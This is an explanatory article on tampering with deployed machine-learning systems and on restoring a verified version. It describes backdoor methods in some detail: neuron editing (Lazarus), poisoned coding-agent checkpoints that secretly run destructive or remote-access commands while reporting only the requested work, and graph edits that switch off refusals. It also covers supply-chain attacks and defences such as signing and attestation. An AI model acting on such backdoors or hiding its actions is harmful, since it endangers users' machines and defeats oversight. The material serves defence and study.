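# Detecting tampering with deployed machine-learning systems and restoring a verified version

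## What can be tampered with in a running system

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The weights then determine how the model responds to new inputs. A deployed model runs inside a larger system of data feeds, settings and ordinary software. Tampering is any deliberate change to that system that alters its behaviour without the operator's approval.

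Attackers can add or alter examples in the data a model learns from (data poisoning), or change the finished model or its surroundings directly (model manipulation). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "model poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks for an adversary who controls the model's parameters, while Microsoft has used the same term for hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the weights. The difference between data poisoning and model manipulation matters most for recovery. Restoring a copy of the model from before the change is enough to undo manipulation, but after poisoning, even last week's copy may have learned from the same bad data, and retraining on that data brings the fault back.

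Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want the system to fail in general, which NIST classes as an attack on availability. For example, a spam filter that learns from enough bad examples will block ordinary mail until people switch it off. Measurements of overall accuracy catch this damage, though slowly. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger (a word, a pattern or some other condition) is in the input. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it produces the attacker's result. NIST also describes targeted poisoning, which makes the model wrong about a few chosen cases without a trigger. According to NIST, a backdoor planted through data requires control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. However, an attacker can avoid having to control the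 input by picking a trigger that will turn up by itself, such as a date.

### Two invented systems and their parts

Two systems, both invented for illustration, make the parts easier to picture.

The first is a bank's fraud model. It scores 200,000 transactions a day, of which 0.5%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. It catches 90% of those, so about 100 frauds a day get through. The bank retrains it every Sunday on the last 90 days of records, or 18 million transactions. Confirming whether a payment was fraudulent takes about 30 days, so roughly a third of the records have unconfirmed labels at each retraining.

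The second is an assistant that answers questions for a company's staff. The company downloaded a language model and added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the base model. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The company then connected a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents from which the software copies relevant passages into each prompt. Nobody at the company trained the base model or saw its training data.

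Training data is the part that outsiders can most easily reach. A thief with access to the bank's database could relabel frauds as honest payments. A thief without that access could still make thousands of small, genuine purchases that resemble a planned fraud, which the bank would correctly label as legitimate. NIST calls this second kind of attack "clean-label" poisoning because the attacker doesn't control the labels. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and lists one on spam filters from 2008. A bad record stays in the bank's 90-day window for twelve or thirteen Sunday retrainings.

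A model's weights are stored in files, and anyone who can write to those files can edit or replace them. Most downloaded models are checkpoints, copies of the weights that somebody else saved at one moment in training. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, showed that editing a few neurons can make a language model output an attacker's command when a trigger appears in its input. They searched the model's final feed-forward block for dormant neurons, which can be removed with barely any change to the model's predictions on normal input. They rewrote each chosen neuron to stay near zero until the trigger appears and then push one token (a word or piece of a word) of the command into the output, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons. On an 8-billion-parameter model with more than 12,000 dormant neurons, seven edited neurons fitted on 23 example runs produced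 the command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the untriggered ones. The method was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where the same 23 examples gave a success rate of 51% and about 2,400 examples gave 83.7%.

This attack, which its inventors call Lazarus, requires write access to the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that an attacker could get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Models that a company builds itself are therefore exposed, as well as those it downloads. As of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique.

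An attacker can edit an adapter in the same ways as the weights, and an adapter is easier to overlook. It is stored in its own small file, so an attacker can replace the assistant's adapter without changing the much larger base model the company downloaded.

Before any input reaches the weights, other code turns it into numbers. In a language model, the tokenizer does this by splitting text into tokens and looking up a number for each. If someone swaps two entries in its table, the model receives one token where the user typed the other. The bank's equivalent is preprocessing code that computes features such as the payment amount relative to a customer's average. If someone edits that code to divide amounts by 100 for a single merchant, large thefts there will reach the model as small payments, even though its weights are intact.

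The computational graph is the ordered list of operations that the software applies to the input using the weights. Some file formats store the graph with the weights. An attacker can add a branch that compares the input with a pattern and, on a match, returns a fixed result instead of the real one. This creates a backdoor without changing any weights. Fine-tuning changes only weights, so it won't remove the branch.

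Settings are the easiest target. The system prompt, which contains the instructions that the operator places before every conversation, is often one entry in a configuration file. An attacker can add one sentence instructing the assistant to recommend a particular supplier. The bank has no system prompt, but it has a threshold above which it blocks a payment, and an attacker who raises that threshold lets more fraud through without changing the model.

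Adding a false document to the retrieval index counts as manipulating the model's surroundings, although people commonly call it "poisoning". The model learns nothing from the document, which takes effect at the next question that retrieves it and stops when someone deletes it. If the company uses the same documents to train its next adapter, however, the false document becomes poisoned training data.

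The serving code loads the model, passes requests to it and returns the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists several ways to compromise this code: packages with names that imitate popular ones, compromised maintainers' accounts, and malicious updates to legitimate packages. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that in November 2026 two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, stole cloud and code-hosting credentials as soon as Python started. Microsoft warns that an attacker can also put malicious code into a model file or its metadata so that merely loading the model runs it.

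### Coding agents that turn on their users

Coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading and editing files and running commands, are the best current example of the whole problem. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post published on Microsoft's security blog on 12 November 2026, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built such agents and measured them in *Kerkoporta*, a paper that shares three authors with the post.

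The attacker fine-tunes an open model (trains it further on a smaller dataset), publishes the checkpoint with an attractive claim about its abilities, and then has no further control over it. A user downloads the model, runs it as an agent, and asks it, for example, to find leftover to-do notes in a project. When the agent opens a file containing the trigger, it issues a command the attacker chose alongside the search, and the harness, the software that executes the agent's commands, runs both. The final reply mentions only the to-do notes. The researchers tried three commands. One deletes the working folder, one installs a hook that leaks every later command the user types, and one opens a connection that lets the attacker control the machine.

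The attacker chooses a trigger map τ, which inserts the trigger into an ordinary input x; a payload map π, which turns the ordinary output y into the attacker's output; and a poison rate ρ, which is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Training on the clean pairs (x, y) together with the poisoned pairs (τ(x), π(y)) yields a model that gives y for x and π(y) for τ(x). For every poisoned example, Syros and colleagues also added a copy of the same episode without the trigger, so that the model would connect the attacker's command with the trigger rather than its context. Poisoned examples then make up ρ/(1 + 2ρ) of the training set, or a quarter at ρ = 50%.

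The attack needed a high poisoning rate (ρ). In code repositories unlike those in training, the command tested at low rates never succeeded at a ρof 10% or below. Average success across the three commands and two model sizes ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% at a rate of 25%, and from 84.1% to 94.8% at 50%. The attack therefore suits someone who publishes a whole checkpoint or controls most of a dataset better than someone who slips a few files into another person's dataset. However, a cruder backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish, has taken only 250 planted documents in pretraining data.

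The backdoor was hard to detect from benchmark scores. Planting it lowered the smaller model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of work in a command-line terminal, from 31.0% to 24.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards correct solutions, then raised the score to 35.6%, above the clean model's, with an attack success rate of 96.2%. The larger model recovered less well. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the clean version scored 54.3% and the backdoored version scored 47.3% after reinforcement learning, largely because it ran out of time more often. Someone would need the clean score to notice this drop.

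### Failures that resemble tampering

A drop in performance or a strange answer usually has a duller cause than an attacker, and each cause calls for its own remedy.

Drift is a change in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that no attacker caused. If customers start using a new payment app, the bank's model will start missing fraud even though none of its files have changed. Restoring an older model makes this worse, because the older model was trained on even less data from the app.

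A failing memory chip can flip a bit in a loaded weight while the file on disk stays correct. Checking the file won't reveal the error, but reloading the file on working hardware will fix it. Attackers can also cause such errors deliberately, which is called fault injection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of models on microcontrollers that classifies fault injection as a hardware attack.

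Model manipulation most closely resembles ordinary bugs. An engineer who breaks the preprocessing code by mistake and an intruder who breaks it on purpose can leave identical files behind. Microsoft notes that "benign failures", like backdoors, could produce behaviour that looks normal until specific conditions arise. A record of who made the change and who approved it distinguishes tampering from a mistake, which is one reason to keep such records before anything goes wrong.

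Deceptive inputs exploit a model that nobody has altered. In evasion attacks, as NIST calls them, the attacker modifies an input so that the model gets it wrong even though it still resembles the original. Language models also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Zeng and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from a backdoor in the model's weights. An injected instruction has to be somewhere in the input, where a defender can try to filter it out, whereas a backdoor lets harmless content, such as a date on a screen, trigger the behaviour the attacker wants.

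A simple first test is to run the suspicious input through both the live system and a stored copy of the approved version. If both misbehave, the input is the more likely cause, and restoring the stored copy won't help. If only the live system misbehaves, something in it has changed. The test fails when the stored copy contains the same backdoor as the live one.

Detectors that try to sort these cases automatically also flag some clean items. The share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags is its false-positive rate. At the bank's scale, even a low rate produces many false alarms. A screen with a 1% rate, run over 18 million untampered records, would flag 180,000 of them.

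### Three claims inside "verified version"

An operator needs a verified version of the system to detect changes and to have something to restore. A verified version is a complete stored release whose files match a signed manifest and whose origin and behaviour somebody has checked. The manifest lists every file in the release with its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The signature shows who approved the list. Calling a version "verified" therefore makes three claims, that the files are unchanged, that their origin is known and that someone has tested the behaviour, and any one of these can be true while another is false.

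Suppose the company with the assistant had downloaded one of the Kerkoporta checkpoints. Every file would match the publisher's hashes, because the backdoor was there before anyone computed them. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it. The company would lack the part of that record that matters here, because it would know the uploader's name but nothing about the training data. Syros and colleagues note that no established procedure exists for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

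Plugins for coding agents could be tampered with even though their origin was on record. Marketplaces tied each plugin to a specific, reviewed version of its source code, but four major agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, never checked that the files they received matched that version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes the resulting flaw, Plugin4Shell, which researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. An attacker could use it to run code on a developer's machine without the developer clicking anything.

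Lazarus covers the remaining case, in which an attacker rewrites the model's files. The edited Qwen3.6-27B scored close to the original on AIME, a mathematics contest, and on Terminal-Bench, so an operator who relied on those tests would have missed the tampering. A hash comparison would have detected it immediately, provided the operator had a hash of the original.

Even together, the three claims do not prove that a model has no faults. Zeng and colleagues advise treating audits as evidence, not guarantees, because a model can pass every evaluation and still misbehave under a trigger that nobody tried.

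After an incident, the operator performs a rollback, replacing the version in service with an earlier verified one, called the restore point. The choice of restore point depends on the dwell time, the time between the start of tampering and its discovery. Suppose an attacker's poison cuts the bank's catch rate from 90% to 80%, letting another 100 frauds a day through. Confirmed labels take about 30 days to arrive. By the time the first ones do, the bank has missed about 3,000 extra frauds and retrained the model four or five times, and none of the retrained models can serve as a restore point. If no clean version survives, the operator has to repair the model. One method is corrective unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of corrupted training data when only part of that data has been identified.

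For each part, the table lists a check that can reveal a change and a way to fix it. None of the checks is certain to succeed, and every fix works only if the stored copy or source is clean.

| Part altered | Check that can reveal it | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Comparison with recorded hashes and provenance; screening for unusual records | Removal of the bad records and retraining, or a model from before they arrived |
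| Weights | Comparison with the manifest or the declared base model; backdoor tests | Stored weights from before the change |
| Adapter | Comparison with its own entry in the manifest; a trial run without it | Stored adapter, or a new one trained on clean data |
| Tokenizer and preprocessing | Comparison with the manifest; fixed test inputs with known numerical results | Stored files from the same release as the weights |
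| Computational graph | Comparison of its operations with the approved list | Stored graph, or a fresh export from trusted code |
| System prompt and other settings | Comparison with the approved text and values; the log of changes | Approved copy |
| Retrieval index | Comparison with the source documents; the log of additions | Deletion of the false documents, or a rebuild from trusted sources |
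| Serving code | Comparison of installed packages with approved versions and hashes | Clean installation of approved versions, plus new credentials if the old ones were exposed |

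## Recording a trusted version before deployment

Most of the checks in the table above compare the running system with an approved copy, so the operator has to record that copy before anyone has a reason to doubt it. The work has six steps:

1. List every file that can affect the system's behaviour.
2. Compute a hash of each file.
3. Write the file names and hashes into a manifest.
4. Sign the manifest.
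5. Enter the signature in a log, public or internal, whose past entries nobody can quietly change.
6. Store the whole release where the serving system can read it but not write to it.

An intruder who takes over a serving machine also gets its permissions. If that machine can overwrite the release store, the intruder can replace both the live model and the stored copy, leaving no trusted version to restore. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes one way to prevent this. Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, can mount a packaged model as a read-only volume and look it up by its hash. A hash always refers to the same bytes, while a name such as "latest" can be reassigned to a different file.

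### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore check a 16-gigabyte model by hashing it again and comparing the 64 characters with those recorded before deployment. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) reports that hashing and checking a one-gigabyte file took 3.3 seconds. At that speed, the 16-gigabyte model would take just under a minute.

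A hash alone does not identify who computed it. Dhekne replaced both a model and its unsigned manifest, and the checking tool accepted the replacements because they matched each other.

Digital signatures make changes to the manifest detectable. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to sign the manifest, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest. HMAC, a simpler method, uses one secret for both signing and checking, so anyone who can check a release can also forge one.

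A Merkle tree extends hashing to very large files and long lists. Software splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For four blocks with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root is H(H(h₁‖h₂)‖H(h₃‖h₄)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Someone who trusts the root can check the third block with only that block, h₄ and H(h₁‖h₂). The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with file size. A 16-gigabyte file split into one-megabyte blocks has 16,384 (2¹⁴) blocks, and checking any one of them takes 14 extra hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes.

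### From manifest to log entry

The main standard for signing models is Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing, or OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a separate signature file, so signing does not change the model's own files. The signature file contains a list of the model's files, a hash for each, and one signature over the whole list.

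A single signature over the list is safer than one signature per file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people can mix individually signed files from different releases. An attacker could pair this month's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

The signature file contains the manifest, written as an "in-toto statement", a standard structure for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. A "Sigstore bundle" wraps the envelope and adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

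Sigstore is an open-source project that lets people sign models without keeping a private key for years. An engineer, or the automated pipeline that trained the model, logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a transparency log called Rekor, a public list that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Rekor is built as a Merkle tree, so it can return a short proof that the entry is in the log. Verification still works after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

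To verify a model, the operator gives the tool the model's folder, the signature file and the identity that should have signed it. The tool checks that the certificate names that identity, that the signature matches the manifest and that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration with one of IBM's Granite models, deleting a single configuration file made verification fail with a "signature mismatch". The check needs the expected identity because anyone with an account can produce a valid signature under their own name.

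A public log reveals who signs a company's models and when. Maruseac and colleagues note that a company can instead run a private Sigstore instance or use its own certificates. It should then give control of the log to someone who doesn't release models, or an insider could publish a bad release and delete the evidence.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter it between the two signings.

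### What to record besides the weights

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts signed claims into three kinds: integrity, provenance, and properties such as test scores. Calling a version "verified" involves much the same three kinds of claim. Hashing the weights covers only integrity.

**Training data.** *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes VAMP, a Microsoft scheme that gives every dataset, software component and model its own signed manifest. VAMP hashes small datasets whole and large ones in chunks. It can also hash each minibatch, the group of examples the training algorithm processes at one time, so the training code can check data as it arrives. A model's manifest contains pointers to the manifests of its training data and of any model it started from. If a dataset later turns out to be bad, the operator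 can follow these pointers to find every model that learned from it.

The bank could use such hashes to catch changes to old records. It retrains weekly on 90 days of data, so each training set shares 83 days with the previous one. If the bank keeps one file of transactions and one file of labels per day, the transaction hashes for those 83 days should never change. The label hashes will change for about 30 days while confirmations come in, but any later change needs an explanation. This check would catch a thief who relabels two-month-old frauds as honest payments, but not one who makes small, genuine purchases to mislead the model, because those purchases would already be in the data when the bank first hashed it.

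The company with the assistant can record the training data for its adapter but not for the base model it downloaded. Even for the adapter, anyone checking the record has to trust the signer's claim that the model was trained on that data. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current approaches lack an efficient way to tie training-data records cryptographically to the finished model.

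**Code and library versions.** A library update can change how a model runs even if the model file stays identical. Dhekne's tool, Modelstamp, saves a manifest beside each model with its hash, the Python version and the versions of relevant libraries. It checks all of these before loading the model, which could run code hidden in the file. In 14 controlled tests, Modelstamp reported every library change it should have and no others, including a minor scikit-learn update among six unrelated changes. It tracks only nine libraries, all for conventional data analysis and machine learning, so it suits the bank better than the assistant. It also doesn't track graphics drivers, and by default it warns about a changed library but still loads the model.

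**Compressed copies.** Many people run a quantised model, a compressed copy that stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16. A third party has often made this copy, and the publisher's signature on the original weights doesn't cover it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for compression, so nobody could confirm from the records alone that a copy came from the original. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the main 4-bit files in four repositories with more detail than most, but failed every time when they used only the published information. Once they supplied a missing compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the exact compression recipe for each part,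 they recreated seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. The company should therefore hash the compressed file it serves, and preferably do the compression itself.

Settings and prompts often sit in a database or a cloud console, where a tool that hashes a folder won't find them. The operator has to export them to text files and include those files in the release.

A behavioural baseline consists of scores on fixed tests and outputs for fixed inputs. For example, a bank could store 1,000 transactions with the score its model gave each. A language model's answers vary because of random sampling and small rounding differences between machines, so its operator should run each question several times and record the normal range of answers.

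### A manifest for the assistant

The following manifest is invented, and the table shows only the first four characters of each hash. The manifest would also have a header with the release number, the date, the source of the base model and the name of the person who approved the release.

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| base-4bit.gguf | Compressed base model | 3fa9… |
| adapter.safetensors | Adapter trained by the company | 7d01… |
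| tokenizer.json | Table that turns text into numbers | b26c… |
| packages.lock | Serving code and libraries, with exact versions and hashes | 90e4… |
| settings.json | Sampling settings, search limits and permitted tools | 15d7… |
| system-prompt.txt | Instructions placed before every conversation | c8f2… |
| adapter-data.json | Hashes of the adapter's training examples | 4b3e… |
| baseline.json | Test scores and answers to 200 sample questions | e06a… |

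Suppose an intruder changes one byte of the adapter. Its hash might now begin with a91b instead of 7d01, and verification fails. By comparing the files one by one, the operator can see that the other seven still match and only the adapter has changed. The mismatch doesn't show what the change does, because a backdoor and a harmless edit to a description field would both cause one.

The intruder could write the changed adapter's hash into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match. The intruder could sign the altered manifest with another account, but the tool would reject it because the company configured it to accept only a particular identity. To get a changed adapter past the check, the intruder would have to be able to sign as the company.

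Suppose the company left the system prompt off the list, and an intruder adds a sentence to it favouring one supplier. All seven listed files still match and the signature is valid, so the check passes while staff receive the planted advice. The baseline would reveal the change only if one of the 200 questions concerned suppliers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the same kind of gap, where signatures cover the weights but not the templates and configuration files around them. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack, but few open model hubs do this.

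The table also omits the retrieval index, because staff add documents to it every day. If the main manifest included a hash of the index, the check would fail every morning, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The index needs its own signed list, which the company updates whenever someone approves a new document.

### Who signs models today

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* page explains how to check signed Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) covers Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models. It describes a system that signs each model automatically with the uploader's identity, but calls this an integration in one place and a prototype in another, so it is safer to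 count Kaggle as a trial.

Fewer operators check signatures than these examples might suggest. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that publishers were signing models but that verification during deployment was still manual. Hashing a model while it downloads added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, so delay is a poor reason to skip the check.

The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity in model signing. At the first, a signature ties a model's files to whoever made them, which is roughly what NVIDIA's signatures do. At the second, signatures form a chain, so the assistant's adapter would point to the signed base model it was trained on. The third adds structured records of how the model was made and tested, and rules that software enforces. The company's deployment software could then block any release that lacks either a passing test score or a record of its training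 data.

### Valid signatures on bad releases

A signed model can be unsafe, even though advocates of signing sometimes call it "trusted". The Coalition for Secure AI itself says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Signing a Kerkoporta checkpoint would only preserve its backdoor. Old releases also keep their valid signatures. When Dhekne put back an earlier model with its original signed manifest, Modelstamp accepted the pair. An attacker could do the same to bring back a version with a known weakness, unless the serving system also checks that the release number is current.

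Stolen publishing rights are a more direct problem, as in the Miasma worm attack of June 2026. The worm spread through JavaScript packages rather than models, but those packages carried signatures from Sigstore, which many model publishers also use. They also carried provenance attestations, which are signed statements of how a file was built. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what such a statement contains under the SLSA standard, including the build system's identity, the build instructions and the hashes of the components used.

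The attack began with a Red Hat employee's GitHub account. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that someone used a compromised account to push unauthorised commits (changes to the source code). The company's automated pipeline then built and published the altered code as usual. Microsoft's *preinstall persistence inside red hat npm miasma credential stealing campaign* (2026) counted 32 malicious packages in more than 90 versions, all with authentic provenance signatures. Installing any of them ran a worm that stole passwords and keys for GitHub, cloud services and other systems. The worm used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of other packages, and Microsoft says the worm forged their provenance.

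*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the 32 packages together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. The attestations correctly showed that the files came from Red Hat's pipeline, but Hartman explains that they were no help because an attestation can't show whether an attacker has added steps to the pipeline.

One reply from defenders of signing is that companies can monitor the transparency log. Sigstore's developers argue that a company doing this will notice when a rogue insider releases a model in its name. This works well for a company with few releases. If the assistant's team publishes once a month, a second entry in November stands out. An attacker could tamper with the scheduled release instead, so the monitor should also compare each logged hash with the approved one. Even then, the warning comes after publication. In the Miasma attack, people who installed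 the Red Hat packages straight away had already run the malware.

A company can also require two signatures on each release, one from the pipeline and one from a person who cannot change the code or start a build. The deployment software rejects any release that lacks either. Upwind's *Miasma* analysis says that the attacker's commits bypassed the usual protections and review, and that pushing them was enough to start the publishing process. An attacker with one stolen account could not have supplied both signatures. The second person can still approve a poisoned model if it passes every test, so this rule is better at preventing unauthorised releases than at catching harmful changes in the model's behaviour.

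The last defense is to use short-lived credentials, so that there is no permanent signing key to steal. Red Hat's pipeline already requested a new token each time it published, but the attacker got in through an employee's login. CybelAngel's *Miasma Supply Chain Attack* traces the stolen password and active session cookie, which keeps a user logged in, to an infection about seven weeks before the attack. Credentials for accounts that can start a release therefore have to be short-lived too.

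Operators also have to replace every exposed credential after a breach. By 9 June, the Miasma worm had reached 73 of Microsoft's code repositories, including some from a project that attackers had breached about a month earlier. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reported that the security firm Cloudsmith believed some credentials from the earlier breach had probably never been replaced.

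## Checking that the model in service is the approved one

A signed release in the store does not show that the copy answering requests is the approved one, because several programs handle the files in between. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to corrupt a model already in service: through the update system, the environment the model runs in, and the repository or registry that holds it. An operator therefore has to compare the model with the approved version at each stage as it moves from download to disk to memory.

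### Downloading and loading

The download request should specify a hash. If the company's deployment script asks for the "latest" version of its base model, whoever controls the publisher's account decides what the company runs next, and two servers that start an hour apart may load different models. A script that requests a fixed hash and checks the result gets either the approved bytes or an error. To update the model, somebody then has to test the new version, sign a new manifest and change the hash in the script.

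A model's files can still change on disk after the model is approved. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) argues for checking a model every time before use, and cites an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. The server should compare the files with the manifest whenever it starts, then load the same read-only copy it just checked. If it checks a file and later reopens it by name, an intruder can swap the file in between.

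Loading a model file can run an attacker's code. Pickle, a Python format common among PyTorch models, can contain instructions that Python executes while it rebuilds the model. The SafeTensors format prevents this by storing only weights. Most scanners for the riskier formats search the file for the names of dangerous functions, and attackers get past them by using other functions that do the same thing.

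*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which runs the model in a separate process and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. ModelShield links each call to the loading or inference step that caused it, then compares the sequence with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. The linking matters because loading a harmless model can also produce thousands of system calls. In an earlier method without this linking, 84% of the flagged models were false positives.

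Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine, and people had downloaded it 108 times before ModelShield detected it three days after upload. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its screening, detected 56% of the 41, and the best of the four static scanners detected 93%. This comparison somewhat overstates ModelShield's advantage, because the 41 exclude any malicious models it missed. The median scan took 12.3 seconds, so a company could easily scan every model it considers.

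ModelShield generates an input of the right type for each model, so code triggered only by a particular input or date will probably stay dormant during the scan. A backdoor in the weights makes no suspicious system calls, so detecting one requires the behavioural tests described in a later section.

### Comparing graphs after conversion

Many operators convert a model before serving it, for instance to ONNX, a format that stores the computational graph so that different software and hardware can run it. Like compression, conversion produces a new file that the publisher's signature doesn't cover. Anyone who can interfere with the conversion can tamper with the model when operators already expect the file to change.

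Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, added operations to the computational graphs of two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The operations check the prompt for a trigger phrase and, if it is there, cancel the internal signal that makes the model refuse harmful requests. On a standard set of harmful prompts, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Responses took 1.2% longer, or about 5 milliseconds on top of 400. The weights did not change, so a checksum of the weights alone would still match.

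Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the whole graph, including the order of its operations, and comparing every deployed graph with a stored baseline. They also want public registries of graph hashes for well-known models. Until those exist, the company has to make its own baseline. It can convert the signed original on a clean machine, using a fixed version of the converter, and record the hash of the result. Repeating the conversion on a second machine guards against one compromised converter.

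If the deployed graph doesn't match, a comparison tool can list the operations that appear in only one of the two versions. An engineer then has to account for each added constant, condition or connection. Searching for "if" operations is not enough, because Schulz and colleagues disguised theirs as a matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in a language model.

Some differences will have innocent causes. Schulz and colleagues cite a test of ONNX's optimiser on more than 500 models, in which about 9% of the optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model and nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy. An unexplained difference is therefore a good reason to reject the file and convert again, but weak evidence of an attack. Running the original and converted models on the same inputs will catch many conversion bugs, but it will reveal a hidden branch only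 if one of the inputs happens to contain the trigger.

### Rechecking the weights in GPU memory

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Operators usually hash the model file on the main processor (CPU) and then copy the weights to the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a paper from Intel Labs, points out that an attacker with access to GPU memory or to the connection between the CPU and GPU can alter the weights after the check. Hashing the copy in GPU memory detects such changes, and the operator can repeat this check while the model is in service.

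Repeated checks are practical only if hashing is fast. A CPU normally hashes a file in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. Gan and Ghodsi instead split the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashed the blocks in parallel on thousands of GPU threads, and combined the hashes in a Merkle tree. Their largest model had 1.6 billion parameters and filled 8.6 gigabytes, or about a million blocks.

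Hashing that model on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Gan and Ghodsi found that an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, ran SHA-256 1.1 to 30 times faster than the CPU across the models and designs they tested. It ran SHA3 up to 269 times faster; modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256 but not for SHA3. On an A100 server GPU, SHA-256 ran up to 52 times faster than on the CPU. Hashing the largest model's weights in place took 54 megabytes of extra memory, while first gathering them into one continuous block took another 8.6 gigabytes.

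There is less evidence for today's larger models. The Intel paper describes the improvement for a 100-gigabyte model as "from minutes to seconds" but gives no benchmark figures. If a check took two seconds and ran every ten minutes, it would use about 0.3% of the GPU's time and would detect a lasting change to the weights within ten minutes.

The operator also needs the right hash to compare against. The root of a Merkle tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same data, and serving software may merge layers, compress weights or divide them among several GPUs as it loads them. The simplest solution is to load the approved release on a trusted machine with the same settings, hash the weights in memory there, and add the result to the manifest. Recording one hash per layer lets the operator see which layer changed.

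### What remote attestation adds

An intruder who controls the server can also make its checking program report a match whatever is in memory. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware produce the evidence:

1. As the protected system starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
2. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the server a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the number with a key that ordinary software cannot read.
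4. The verifier compares the hashes with the approved values and, if they match, sends the server traffic or the key to decrypt the model.

The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old report. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) provide attestation for virtual machines and isolate their memory from the host's operating system. The GPU also has to be inside the protected area. Gan and Ghodsi note that NVIDIA supports this on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The Intel paper still lists hardware attestation as a future feature of its framework, because it depends on TDX Connect, an extension that links the protected virtual machine securely to the GPU.

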